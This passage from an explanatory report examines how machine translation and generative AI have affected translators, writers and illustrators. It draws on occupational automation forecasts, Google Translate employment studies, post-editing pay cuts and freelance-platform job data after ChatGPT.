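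Proofreading is the closest job to copyediting in their data. In 1977 a proofreader's tasks included placing the proof and the original side by side on a reading board. Computers removed simple tasks like this but left checking grammar and correcting errors, so the average expertise the job required rose. In taxi driving, the expertise required fell. Thompson explains in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* that satellite navigation made drivers' knowledge of the streets unnecessary, which brought in many more drivers at lower pay.

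Translation could follow either path. The expert part of the job survives if clients still want someone who knows both languages to check the software's draft against the original, but far more people can do the work if clients are satisfied with someone who can tidy up the English. Some early evidence from other jobs suggests that this distinction still matters with generative AI. Steele and Cruz cite a 2026 study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job postings in 39 countries, in which pay rose slightly after ChatGPT's launch in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks.

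### The forecast of 2013 and its successors

Frey and Osborne (2013) argued in *The Future of Employment* that computers no longer needed a programmer to write down the rules for a task, because they could learn patterns from enough data. They concluded that almost any task could already be automated in principle, except those that need fine perception and handling of objects, creativity, or social skill.

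Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, judged by hand whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. A statistical model learned how those judgments related to government ratings of the occupations, including how much originality, persuasion and manual dexterity each required. It then used the ratings to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. The model sometimes contradicted the judgments it had learned from. For example, the researchers had marked restaurant servers as safe, but the model gave them a 94% chance of automation, as American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions from Artificial Intelligence* points out.

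In March 2023, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania released their exposure ratings. They asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality, and counted a task as half exposed if this would require additional software. Human raters and GPT-4 both rated every task. In July 2025, Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft published *Working with AI*, based on actual use. They sorted 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot by work activity, then ranked occupations by how many of their activities appeared and how well the chatbot had performed them.

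| Official category | Frey and Osborne: probability of automation | Eloundou and colleagues: share of tasks exposed | Microsoft: rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | 82.5% (human raters) | 5th |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 4.2% | not in the top five | outside the top 40 |
| Editors | 5.5% | not in the top five | 21st |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 82.4% (human raters) | 1st |
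| Proofreaders and copy markers | 84% | 95.5% (GPT-4) | 19th |

The three columns measure different things, so only the rankings can be compared. Proofreaders scored high every time, and translators moved from the middle to the top. Writers moved the most. In 2013, 122 occupations ranked as safer than theirs and nearly 580 as more at risk. Manual workers moved the other way. Frey and Osborne gave roofers a 90% chance of automation and dishwashers 77%, but both were among the 40 lowest-scoring occupations in Microsoft's ranking. The link between pay and risk also reversed. Frey and Osborne found the greatest risk in badly paid jobs, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that recent measures mostly show higher exposure in well-paid ones.

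Frey and Osborne were wrong about creative work largely because they thought a program would need a clear statement of what makes a text or picture good, which people disagree about and cannot fully put into words. Generative AI does not need one. A language model learns from billions of sentences that people have written, and then from people's ratings of its answers. Frey and Osborne had described this way around unstated rules for translation, where Google improved its software by comparing the output with United Nations documents translated by experts, but they did not extend the argument to originality.

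To train their models, developers could also copy enormous amounts of text and captioned pictures from the internet at little cost. The internet held no comparable record of how roofers use their hands, and a robot that could learn from one would still be expensive to build. So Frey and Osborne's general principle, that computers can learn whatever they have enough data for, has held up better than their list of exceptions.

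Part of the reversal comes from how later researchers measured exposure. Eloundou and colleagues rated mainly what software can do with text, which raises writers' scores relative to illustrators'. Records of chatbot use will always include little manual work such as roofing. Microsoft's data also include many people who were not at work. Someone who asks Copilot to translate a menu raises the translators' score, even though that person would never have hired a translator.

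## Translators, from the Google Translate app to 2026

Translators had to compete with software at their main task more than a decade before writers and illustrators did, so the record of its effects on them is the longest. American data show that the software slowed the growth of translation jobs from 2010 on. More recently, translators have complained mostly about pay and the work itself, because agencies now often hire them to correct a machine's draft instead of translating.

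### Two changes in the software

Engineers first demonstrated machine translation in 1954, on an IBM 701 computer. A critical American report of 1966, known as ALPAC, led funders to spend less on the research for years. Babel Fish began offering free translation on the web in 1997, and Google Translate followed in 2006, as Carl Benedikt Frey, who co-wrote the 2013 forecast, recounts in an essay for the Convoco foundation.

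Google's first translation system was statistical. It compared huge numbers of documents that existed in two languages, counted how often a phrase in one matched a phrase in the other, and assembled new translations from the most likely pieces. Because it handled a few words at a time, it often garbled long sentences. In 2010 Google released Translate as a phone app. The quality was much the same, but anyone with a phone could now get the gist of a foreign text in seconds for free.

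In late 2016 Google began replacing the statistical system with a neural one. A neural network converts a whole sentence into numbers, then produces the translation one word at a time, using the entire original and the words already produced. The results read much more smoothly but can be harder to check, because a fluent mistranslation doesn't look wrong. In 2017 Google used a new network design, the transformer, for translation, and ChatGPT uses the same design, as Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* points out.

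Translators supplied some of the training material themselves. For decades, many have used translation memories, which store each sentence beside its translation for reuse. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) argues that these files also recorded translators' judgments in a form that developers could use to train AI.

### Google Translate and American jobs

If machine translation takes work from translators, their numbers should have grown least where people took it up fastest. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, tested this across 695 local labor markets in the United States. Nobody records how many people in each market use Google Translate, so they measured how often people searched for it on Google. They compared this with the number of translators and interpreters in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey of households, and with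 wages and job advertisements.

For each extra percentage point of growth in Google Translate use, employment of translators and interpreters grew by about 0.7 points less. For example, if use rose by 10 points more in one city than in another, and the second city's translation workforce grew by 20%, the first city's would have grown by about 13%. Frey puts the national shortfall between 2010 and 2023 at about 28,000 jobs.

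These jobs never appeared, so a simple count of translators would not show the loss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 73,900 translators and interpreters in 2025, which implies that the shortfall left the occupation more than a quarter smaller than it would have been, though the two figures come from different sources. Most of the shortfall must come from older and weaker software, because ChatGPT was available for only the last year or so of the period.

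Google Translate use and translators' jobs could also be correlated for some other reason. For example, a company that closes its export office cuts translation work regardless of how much local residents use Google Translate. Llanos-Paredes and Frey addressed this in two ways in their full paper. They used an instrumental variable, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did with European robot purchases. The instrument had to change how much people use Google Translate without affecting translators' jobs by any other route. They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the analysis where Google Translate should make no difference, so finding the same link there would mean something else was causing it. Both checks supported the finding, although no test can fully prove that an instrument affects jobs only through Google Translate use.

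The effect reached beyond professional translators. In areas that used machine translation heavily, employers advertised fewer jobs requiring Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German. Frey reports smaller declines in information technology and engineering. Nurses and sales assistants hired partly for their Spanish also do some translating, so part of the loss fell on a skill used in many occupations. The power loom had no such effect, because few people outside the weaving trade earned money from knowing how to weave.

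Frey also reports that the American translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. That is a rise of about 10%, while consumer prices rose by about 18%, so sales fell slightly after inflation. People had far more text translated than before, but much of it was free, and there is no sign that cheaper translation brought in enough extra paid work to make up for that.

### Objections to the search measure

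Gomes, in *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, reports the objections of Gabriel Fairman, founder of the translation-software company wxrks. Fairman says that ordinary people use Google Translate to read web pages, while companies, which pay for most translation, buy it through vendors on long contracts. He adds that agencies already have networks of freelancers and seldom advertise, so a drop in job postings does not necessarily mean less work, and that jobs missing in the United States may have moved to cheaper countries.

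Fairman is right that searches are a crude measure of what businesses do, but a crude measure usually makes a real link look weaker and is less likely to create a false one. The finding would be false only if search interest rose in the same places where something else was reducing translators' jobs, which the instrument and placebo tests are meant to detect. The point about job postings applies only to the result on language skills, because the count of translators comes from a household survey that includes the self-employed.

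The argument about foreign competition is harder to dismiss. An agency in Boston can send work to Ohio or Brazil as easily as to a translator across the street, so a local labor market is a poor unit of comparison for translation. If a translator loses their job because an agency in another city switched to software, comparing the two cities misses part of the effect. The total of 28,000 is therefore much less certain than the direction of the effect.

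An earlier OECD study, *Not lost in translation*, followed online vacancies for language professionals in 10 countries from 2015 to 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, said in a press release, *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), that translation apps had not reduced the number of postings. That is compatible with Frey and Llanos-Paredes, who find that jobs grew more slowly than they otherwise would have, not that they fell.

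### Google's neural system and a freelance platform

Google switched to neural translation in stages, which allows a sharper test. It moved a first group of languages, including French, German, Spanish and Japanese, in November 2016 and others, such as Russian and Hindi, in 2017. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* (Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal, 2024) uses a difference-in-differences design to compare the number of translation jobs on a large freelance platform in languages that had switched with the number in languages that had not yet done so.

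The number of jobs fell both across the platform and for individual translators, so translators leaving the website cannot fully explain the decline. Translators' earnings fell too, but the price of a job hardly changed. Jobs translating routine texts, which Yilmaz and colleagues call analytical, fell by 13% to 20%, according to the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Jobs translating texts with cultural or emotional content fell less. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, a seminar presentation of the research, draws the same contrast between standardized and creative jobs.

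This pattern is the reverse of what happened to hand-loom weavers, whose pay fell long before their numbers did. One likely reason is that each client on a platform decides separately whether to hire anyone. A small business that is satisfied with Google's translation posts no job, while clients who still want a human translator keep paying the usual price.

The design has a weakness, since Google began with widely used languages, and demand for translation in those languages may have been changing differently anyway. Platform clients also tend to be small buyers with short texts, who can switch to free software more easily than a hospital or law firm. The software has also become much better since 2017. New translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*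 (June 2026).

### How post-editing works

Much freelance translation goes through agencies, which take the order from the client, find a translator and keep part of the fee. Under the older arrangement, the agency sent out the original text and the translator decided how to work on it. In post-editing, the agency first runs the text through a machine translation program, then sends a freelancer the original and the draft, usually side by side and split into sentences. The freelancer checks each sentence against the original and corrects it. Some clients want only the errors of meaning fixed, while others expect a text that reads as though a person had written it. The agency can keep the corrected sentences and use them to improve later drafts.

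The agency normally sets the rate as well, cutting its usual price per word or per minute of video according to how much faster it expects the work to go. Translators bear the risk that this estimate is wrong. A freelancer who accepts a flat rate for a bad draft earns less per hour, and may not know how bad the draft is until they have started.

Who benefits from translation software depends largely on who runs it. A translator who uses it and charges the client the normal price keeps the time saved. When the agency runs it, the saving goes to the agency or its client. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that translators often encounter AI tools in this second way, when they are given a nearly finished text that they only have to "fix". It cites a comparison with Taylorism, the practice of breaking skilled work into small, timed pieces that less expert workers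 can do. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) adds that some online translation platforms are also looking to automate management tasks, including assigning jobs and assessing how well translators did them.

In a discussion of the 2025 European survey, members of ELIA, a European association of language companies, call for paying translators for their expertise instead of by the word. This change would matter most for difficult texts, where a few sentences can take most of the time.

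### What a cut from $5 to $1.50 a minute requires

The Financial Times interviewed Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech. A big agency used to offer $5 per minute of video, but offered $1.50 after it moved to post-editing. The fee for a 45-minute episode fell from $225 to $67.50.

Suppose that translating the episode from scratch took nine hours, so the old fee came to $25 an hour. To earn the same hourly rate from $67.50, the translator must finish in 2 hours and 42 minutes, which is three and a third times as fast as before. Playing the episode through once takes 45 minutes, which leaves just under two hours to check every line against the original, correct the errors, and make sure each subtitle fits the screen and the actor's timing.

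| Time spent on the episode | Hourly pay at $5 a minute | Hourly pay at $1.50 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | $25.00 | $7.50 |
| 6 hours | $37.50 | $11.25 |
| 4.5 hours | $50.00 | $15.00 |
| 2.7 hours | $83.33 | $25.00 |

A translator who works twice as fast with the machine's draft therefore still loses 40% of their hourly pay. The middle column shows what the translator would have earned at the same speed if the agency had not changed the rate.

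A translator whose rate is cut by 70% has to finish in 30% of the time to earn the same hourly income, however long the job used to take. A second translator, who works in Estonian, English and Spanish and specializes in law, finance and academic writing, told the newspaper that agencies in her field had cut per-word rates by about half, so she would have to work twice as fast.

Experimental evidence suggests that the subtitle agency's discount was far larger than the time its translators were likely to save. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) reports an experiment in which 300 professional translators did short tasks with help from language models of different sizes. They finished about 12% faster for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. At that pace, halving the time would take about five tenfold increases, and cutting it by 70% would take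 roughly nine. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the experiment did not involve subtitles and models have since improved for reasons other than computing power. The translators in the experiment also earned more per minute as the models improved, because their fees were not cut when they worked faster.

Post-editing may not be easier than translating from scratch. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that a thorough check means reading both texts at once and questioning each, which he called "two or three times harder than pure translation work". Another translator described hurrying to keep up an hourly rate while afraid of letting an error through. Čermoch found the work tedious and said it had lost the parts he loved. A journalist interviewed this handful of people for a book, and translators with milder experiences may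 have had less to say. But their complaint that the agencies' rates assume too much speed fits the experiment.

Subtitlers' pay was already a problem before ChatGPT. Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas surveyed 1,966 audiovisual translators across Europe between June and September 2022 and found persistent insecurity, with large differences between countries. Machine translation was already in use, but they also describe an increasingly global industry run through platforms, which would have put pressure on rates even without machine translation.

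### Who refuses the work and who takes it

The Financial Times reports that many experienced translators refuse post-editing, and that people with less skill and experience are replacing them as they leave. As early as 2022, 57% of respondents to a survey by the French translators' society said that they turned such work down because it was uninteresting or badly paid.

In the same experiment, less skilled translators gained about four times as much speed from better models as more skilled ones did, which helps explain why they might accept a rate that others refuse. A rate that halves an expert's hourly pay may be tolerable to someone who used to translate slowly, especially if they check less carefully.

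Autor and Thompson's theory is that when an occupation loses expert tasks, pay falls and more people can enter it. This only partly fits translators. Their pay has fallen and entry requirements have loosened, but the number of jobs has not grown. By the newspaper's figures, translators' share of American employment is almost 20% below its peak. The loss of expert tasks alone would not cause that, so clients must also be buying less human translation.

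Some companies now use machine translations without a human check, and the Financial Times reports that more are dropping the check because they find the machine's version good enough. This is an impression from interviews, and nobody has published a count. If the practice spreads, post-editing will have been a temporary stage, as pasting up pages of photographic type was for the printers of the *New York Times*.

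### Surveys in Europe, Britain and Quebec

Professional translators used machine translation in about 30% of their work in 2023, 40% in 2024 and more than half in 2025, according to European Language Industry Survey results collected in *The status of post-editing in the language industry*. This includes translators who run the software themselves as well as those who post-edit for an agency. In a British survey published in 2025, post-editing averaged 23.5% of translators' work, though it made up more than half for almost a fifth of them. Translators who did more of it tended to think their pay was less fair.

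These British figures appear in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026), which reports a similar survey of members of Quebec's professional association in November and December 2025. Most respondents said their work had moved toward post-editing, and many reported losing clients. But 44% had mixed feelings about AI, the most common response, and only about a fifth were negative.

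Several surveys asked translators whether they planned to stay in the profession.

| Survey | Answers |
|---|---|
| France, 2022 | 9% were considering a change of career |
| Britain, published in 2025 | 66% expected to stay for at least five years; the rest were less certain |
| Europe, 2025 | Almost a quarter of freelancers were considering ending their freelance career |
| Quebec, late 2025 | 29.4% were thinking of leaving because of AI, and 17.8% were undecided |

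The apparent rise from 9% to 29% is not a reliable trend, because the figures come from different countries and different questions. Only the Quebec question named AI as the reason. Quebec's translators may also face more pressure than most, since nearly all of them work between English and French, two languages that software handles well. Bowker and Rodrigues note that the Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, plans to cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030.

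In Quebec, 499 of about 2,750 members started the questionnaire and only 175 finished it, so the usual bias toward people who have lost work could be large. The 2025 figure for Europe comes from ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), which received answers from 654 freelancers and 179 mostly small language companies. ELIS Research warns that the answers are opinions and also reflect the general mood of the market. It adds that, according to other research, large international agencies are suffering less and companies that work with speech are doing well. The surveys are therefore good evidence of how small firms and freelancers feel, but weaker evidence about the industry as a whole.

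Newcomers may be losing the work that used to train them. Students and new graduates learned on simple, general texts, which now often go to machine translation. In the Quebec survey, 48 respondents could supervise student placements, and 23 of them had become less willing or were no longer willing to do so. Almost half of all respondents had more than 20 years' experience, and only four had less than three. The survey is weak evidence about beginners, who may never have joined the association, but it suggests that the profession is doing less to replace its older members.

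### Where demand has held up

Translators usually name law, medicine and literature as the fields safest from automation. A mistranslated contract or drug dose can do serious harm, so clients want a qualified person to take responsibility for the translation, and many courts accept only translations signed by a certified translator. A novel depends on its style, and readers notice poor style even when every fact is right.

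The evidence for law and medicine is mixed. Understanding AI found in 2023 that translators in these fields were faring better than others. Healthcare and law are also among the most common specialties of freelancers who answer the European survey, but translators could be moving into these fields because the rest of the market has shrunk. The Estonian translator whose agencies halved their rates works partly on legal texts, so a field can keep its human translators and still pay them much less.

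The platform study is the strongest evidence on creative work because it counts actual jobs. It found smaller losses where the text had cultural or emotional content. But it tested Google's system of 2016 and 2017, and current models write far better. Bowker and Rodrigues report that the European survey of 2026 found more business in entertainment, arts and culture. That category covers much more than novels and poetry, including subtitling, where Čermoch's rate fell by 70%. So the evidence that literary translation is safe is mostly indirect.

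General texts are more exposed than specialized ones. Over half of the Quebec respondents described themselves as at least partly generalists, whereas nearly three quarters of translators surveyed in Belgium and Switzerland were specialists. Many in Quebec now plan to specialize. That can help an individual, but if most generalists move into law and medicine, the competition will push down rates there as well, as it pushed down weavers' rates when former spinners took up weaving.

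Some linguists are moving into other work. *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), a presentation by Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), lists cultural advice, terminology, project management and managing the risks of AI-written text as growing roles. CIOL's members reported falling rates but agreed that human judgment is still essential in legal, creative, public-service and diplomatic work. CIOL also thinks AI is far from reliable enough to interpret speech where the stakes are high.

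These are the views of people with a stake in the answer, but CIOL also gives its members unwelcome news. For years, translators of languages such as Arabic and Chinese could say that the software performed badly in their languages. CIOL now tells them that this is probably no longer true for a growing number of languages.

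## Freelance job postings after ChatGPT and image generators, 2022 to 2026

Google's switch to neural translation in 2016 and 2017 let economists measure lost work in a single trade. After image generators and ChatGPT appeared in 2022, researchers looked for similar losses in several trades at once, using records from Upwork and other freelance platforms. They found that clients hired fewer freelancers for writing and translation. Estimates of the decline range from about 2% to more than 30%, mostly because the studies measured different things.

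### Why freelance platforms reacted first

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, which gave researchers a clear starting date for measuring its effects. About half the jobs on one large freelance platform last three weeks or less, so clients often make new hiring decisions. Salaried work reacts more slowly, because employees also do tasks a chatbot can't, such as attending meetings. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied freelancers for this reason in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*. "There is little friction in this marketplace," Hui told WashU Olin (2023), the business school of Washington University in St. Louis. Platforms also show what clients offer to pay and which contracts each freelancer has completed.

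The starting date for image generators is less precise because DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion opened to the public in stages during 2022. Researchers use dates that differ by several months.

Many people do platform work as a side income, so losing a contract seldom means losing a job. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, reports estimates of 154 million to 435 million online gig workers in 2023, but an earlier estimate for 2020 put the number working full time on freelance platforms at only 2.3 million.

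### Advertised jobs

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, collected nearly 1.4 million job posts from a large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared work that they expected AI to take over with data entry, video and audio jobs, which they considered mostly manual. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for the work they expected AI to take over fell by 21% relative to the manual jobs. The decline was 30% for writing (including editing and proofreading), 21% for software and web development, and 10% for engineering. They left out translation because Google Translate had already changed it.

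The 30% fall in writing posts is relative to manual jobs, which also declined. In the study's summary figures for a typical country, weekly writing posts fell by roughly 39% and manual posts by about 12% on average. Writing therefore kept 61% of its posts and the comparison group kept 88%, and 61 is about 30% less than 88. Most of the fall in the comparison group was in data entry, which lost about a fifth of its posts. If clients were also using AI for data entry, the true effect on writing is larger than 30%. Two newer statistical methods, which rely less on the assumption that the groups would have followed parallel trends without AI, give smaller falls in writing of 21% and 24%.

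Demirci and colleagues measured the change in image work from July 20, 2022. Over the following year, posts for graphic design and 3D modeling fell by 17% relative to the same manual jobs. The fall was already about 13% in the months before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots did not start it. With one of the newer methods, the estimated fall over the year is only 10% and barely distinguishable from zero. There is no separate figure for illustration.

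Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than 3 million posts from another platform into 116 groups by the skills clients asked for. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each group and checked the labels by hand. They called a group substitutable if someone without expertise could use a chatbot to do the work about as well as a freelancer. Twelve groups were substitutable, mostly in writing and translation. Another 59 were complementary, meaning the work still needed an expert but a chatbot could halve the time, and 45 were unaffected.

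Posts for substitutable work fell by 24% relative to posts for unaffected work, which grew by 17%. Much of the gap therefore came from writing and translation missing out on that growth. Teutloff and colleagues put the actual fall at 7% by subtracting one percentage from the other, but multiplying the changes, as their model requires, gives about 11%.

The losses varied a great deal between kinds of writing:

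| Kind of work | Change relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| "About us" pages for websites | −59% |
| Real estate writing | −52% |
| Western European translation | −23% |
| Blog writing | −20% |
| Editing, fiction, scripts for explainer videos | no clear fall |

Some of these groups may have been shrinking already, so the top and bottom of the ranking are more reliable than the exact order. Jobs of three weeks or less fell by about 25%, while longer jobs fell by less, and those declines were not statistically significant. The main weakness is that the labeling was done in 2024, when it was widely known which work had suffered, although the instructions were to consider only what ChatGPT could do at its release.

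### Work and earnings per freelancer

Hui and colleagues followed individual freelancers on Upwork, comparing those who sold services exposed to ChatGPT, such as copyediting and proofreading, with those in administrative work, data entry and video editing. In a summary for the Brookings Institution, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, they report that after ChatGPT's release the exposed freelancers won about 2% fewer contracts per month and earned about 5% less. Graphic designers had similar losses after the image generators appeared. The data cover only six to eight months after each launch, but the losses were still growing at the end of that period.

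*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) covers the longest period, tracking 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. It scores each freelancer's line of work for exposure to AI, with translation highest and photography close to zero. Contracts in the most exposed work fell by 7% relative to work with no exposure, and the drop was almost 10% in the last four quarters. The data include only profiles still visible in March 2026, so they leave out freelancers who had closed their accounts. The true loss is probably larger, since people who found no work had the most reason to leave.

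Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, compared translators and web developers with construction designers, whose work ChatGPT could hardly do. They paired each translator and web developer with a designer who had similar experience, prices and ratings. Translators took on 9% fewer translation jobs in the first ten months of 2023 and earned 30% less from them. Web developers took on 6% more jobs and earned 66% more.

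The result for web developers is doubtful. When Qiao and colleagues extended the comparison to 13 kinds of work, ten gained relative to construction design, and photographers gained the most, with 24% more jobs. A chatbot that writes text is unlikely to have increased photographers' work that much. More likely, construction design declined for unrelated reasons, which would make the estimates for every other trade too high and understate the translators' loss. Matching freelancers to designers differently cuts the web developers' gain in earnings from 66% to 23% and the translators' loss from 30% to 15%.

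### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What the researchers counted | Comparison group | Time after launch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Contracts per freelancer | Administration, data entry, video editing | 6–8 months | −2% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Translation jobs per freelancer | Construction design | 10 months | −9% |
| Siddiq and Zhang | Contracts per freelancer | Work with no AI exposure | over 3 years | −7% |
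| Teutloff and colleagues | Job posts in substitutable work | Unaffected work | about 9 months | −24% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Job posts in writing | Data entry, video, audio | 8 months | −30% |

Studies that count job posts all find much larger effects than those that count work per freelancer, partly because many posts never lead to a contract. In Demirci and colleagues' data, clients hired someone for only about a quarter of posts. Clients who post only to check prices may be the first to turn to a chatbot.

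But most of the difference probably comes from how researchers handle months without work. If 20 of 100 freelancers get one job each in a normal month, and only 15 do after a new tool appears, the number of jobs has fallen by a quarter. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn changes into percentages, but zero has no logarithm, so they add one to everybody's count to keep idle freelancers in the data. An idle freelancer then counts as 1 and a busy one as 2, and the average logarithm falls by the equivalent of only 3.4%.

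Siddiq and Zhang used this method, and more than half of their quarterly records show no contracts. Qiao and colleagues also kept months without work, which make up about four fifths of their records for translators, so they must have made a similar adjustment. In their study, business writers took on about 8% fewer jobs each, but the total number of writing jobs that clients filled on the platform fell by 24%, which is close to the estimates based on posts. The 2% fall that Hui and colleagues report may well understate the total decline in the same way.

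Earnings are distorted in the opposite direction. If each job in the example pays $300, adding one dollar to everybody's earnings and taking logarithms gives a 25% fall in the average. The same calculation in cents gives a 40% fall. A gap like the one between translators' 30% loss of earnings and 9% loss of jobs can therefore appear even when prices have not changed, so it does not show that the price of a job collapsed.

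Demirci and colleagues compared writing with work that was shrinking, while Teutloff and colleagues compared it with work that was growing. That difference alone could have produced very different results, but their estimates were 30% and 24%, which makes it more likely that they are roughly right for the first year.

### The pandemic boom and clients who left

Clients bought a lot of remote work during the pandemic and may have cut back from 2022 on. But data entry and video editing went through the same boom, so its end could explain the results only if it came later or more sharply for writing than for those jobs.

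Demirci et al. and Teutloff et al. both find that the groups they compared followed similar trends before the launches, and neither finds an effect when the analysis is repeated with a false launch date. Image work began to fall behind in the summer of 2022 and writing only that winter, which fits the separate launches of image generators and ChatGPT better than the end of a single boom. Posts also fell more for types of work that people often searched for alongside ChatGPT on Google.

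A slump in marketing could still explain part of this, since it would reduce demand for blogs and company web pages but not novels. It would not so easily explain why translation from and into Western European languages fell further than translation from and into Arabic or Hebrew, unless European clients happened to cut back at that moment. Chatbots translate better between Western European languages, which could explain the difference. A slump should also have ended by now, but Siddiq and Zhang find that the gap between exposed and unexposed work was widest in 2025 and early 2026.

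Alternatively, clients may have taken their work to a different website. Teutloff and colleagues report that traffic to their platform stayed about constant around ChatGPT's release, though they cannot rule out that the platform changed its prices or marketing for particular kinds of work. The Online Labour Index gives a better test because it counted new projects on several platforms. According to the Online Labour Observatory, the research project that publishes the index, it covered the five largest English-language platforms, which had at least 70% of the market by traffic, and from 2020 also some Spanish and Russian ones. If a client moved from one of these platforms to another, the index would still count their new projects.

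The Observatory's *Has ChatGPT affected online labour demand?* reports that writing and translation projects were about 10% below their average before ChatGPT. Software work did not clearly change, and creative and multimedia work rose by around 5%. Clerical projects also fell, but their decline began before ChatGPT. The Financial Times, using the Observatory's index, reports a much larger fall for translation alone, almost half in two years. The two figures don't conflict, because the 10% is an average over the whole period for a broad category, while the translation figure is for one trade at the end of two years. Neither figure is based on a comparison group, and some of the fall in translation may be a continuation of the decline that Google's neural system started. Data collection for the index stopped in 2024, according to a post by Marianne Furr on the Observatory's website.

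Platforms also have no record of the work when a client keeps a favorite freelancer and pays them directly. But there's no obvious reason why writers' clients, and not video editors' clients, would have started doing this in the winter of 2022.

### Pay per job

Clients did not offer much less for the jobs they still posted. Demirci and colleagues found that clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release raised the most they were willing to pay for writing and coding by about 6% relative to manual work. Teutloff and colleagues found no statistically significant change in budgets, but their best estimate is a 12% fall for substitutable work, and their data are compatible with anything from no change to a fall of nearly a quarter.

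Average budgets can stay steady even when pay for a given job falls. If clients give the easy, cheap jobs to a chatbot, the remaining jobs are harder on average, and the average budget rises even if nobody offers more for the same work. Demirci and colleagues found that posts did ask for more skills, but only 0.5% more, so this change in the mix of jobs can't fully explain the steady budgets.

Applications per post in substitutable work also rose by 22%, because the number of posts fell while the number of applications stayed about the same. If every applicant to a post is equally likely to be hired, each one's chance fell by 18%. Freelancers may therefore have to send more proposals to win the same number of jobs, and platforms do not count that unpaid time as a cut in pay.

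Prices also hardly moved in the earlier platform study of neural translation. A client on Upwork chooses among many freelancers who each set their own rate, so prices can stay the same while the cheaper freelancers get more of the work.

### Top-rated freelancers and cheaper ones

Siddiq and Zhang looked for this shift toward cheaper freelancers. They used a statistical model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win in a quarter from four parts of their profile: self-description, education and past jobs, reputation on the platform, and hourly rate. The researchers then calculated how much each part contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, in the most exposed work, the combined importance of the first three fell by about 8%, while the importance of the hourly rate rose by 1%.

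In the last four quarters, the gap in contracts between the more expensive half of freelancers and the cheaper half narrowed by about 8% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work. The result for the full period was weaker and could be chance. If price mattered more because clients take a high rate as a sign of quality, the expensive freelancers should have gained work instead. Siddiq and Zhang also knew each person's rate and profile only as of March 2026, so they had to assume that these had changed little since 2021.

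Some researchers conclude that clients expect AI to even out the quality of freelancers' work, and so see less reason to pay for a distinguished freelancer. Stephany argues that standardized freelance work suffers most and complex expertise least. Hui and colleagues found that top-rated freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost more contracts and income than their lower-rated peers. Qiao and colleagues report that experienced translators seemed more likely than newer ones to leave the platform.

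This is the opposite of what happened to telephone operators, among whom beginners lost the most work. Teutloff and colleagues offer only partial support, since they found similar falls in posts asking for beginners, intermediate workers and veterans. However, in complementary work such as programming, posts asking for beginners fell by about 15%.

Yiu and colleagues found in a 2026 study that freelancers in fields exposed to AI moved away from their old kind of work and bid for more valuable contracts, but that skills specific to one field made it harder to move. For example, a translator's years of learning Czech are of little use in video editing.

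### When a helpful tool becomes a rival

Qiao and colleagues built a simple model to explain how the same chatbot could help one trade and hurt another. In the model, a is the share of a job's tasks that AI can do. As a rises, freelancers spend less effort on each job, so their cost per job falls from c to (1 − a)c. But more clients also learn to manage without a freelancer, which lowers S(a), the highest price that any client would pay. With n identical freelancers competing, each of them does

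q = (S(a) − (1 − a)c) / (b(n + 1))

jobs, where b measures how fast the price drops as more jobs come onto the market. Work grows as long as an improvement in AI saves freelancers more than it takes off what clients would pay, and shrinks after that.

Suppose, with invented figures, that c is $40 and S(a) is 100 − 60a² dollars. With no AI, the formula's numerator is 60. When AI can do a third of the job, it is about 67, so each freelancer has 11% more work. At two thirds it is back to 60, and when AI can do everything it is 40, a third less than at the start. A freelancer in such a trade would have good reason to welcome the first version of the tool, and could not tell from their own income that later versions would do harm.

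Qiao and colleagues treated the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 as a second improvement and looked for trades that switched between gaining and losing work. Business writers had lost work after the first release and lost another 4% after the second. Financial planners and information security specialists went from gaining work to losing it, though both second-stage changes are small and statistically weak. Their model predicts that no trade will go from losing work to gaining it, and none did, but this is weak support for the model because only three of the 13 trades had lost work after the first release.

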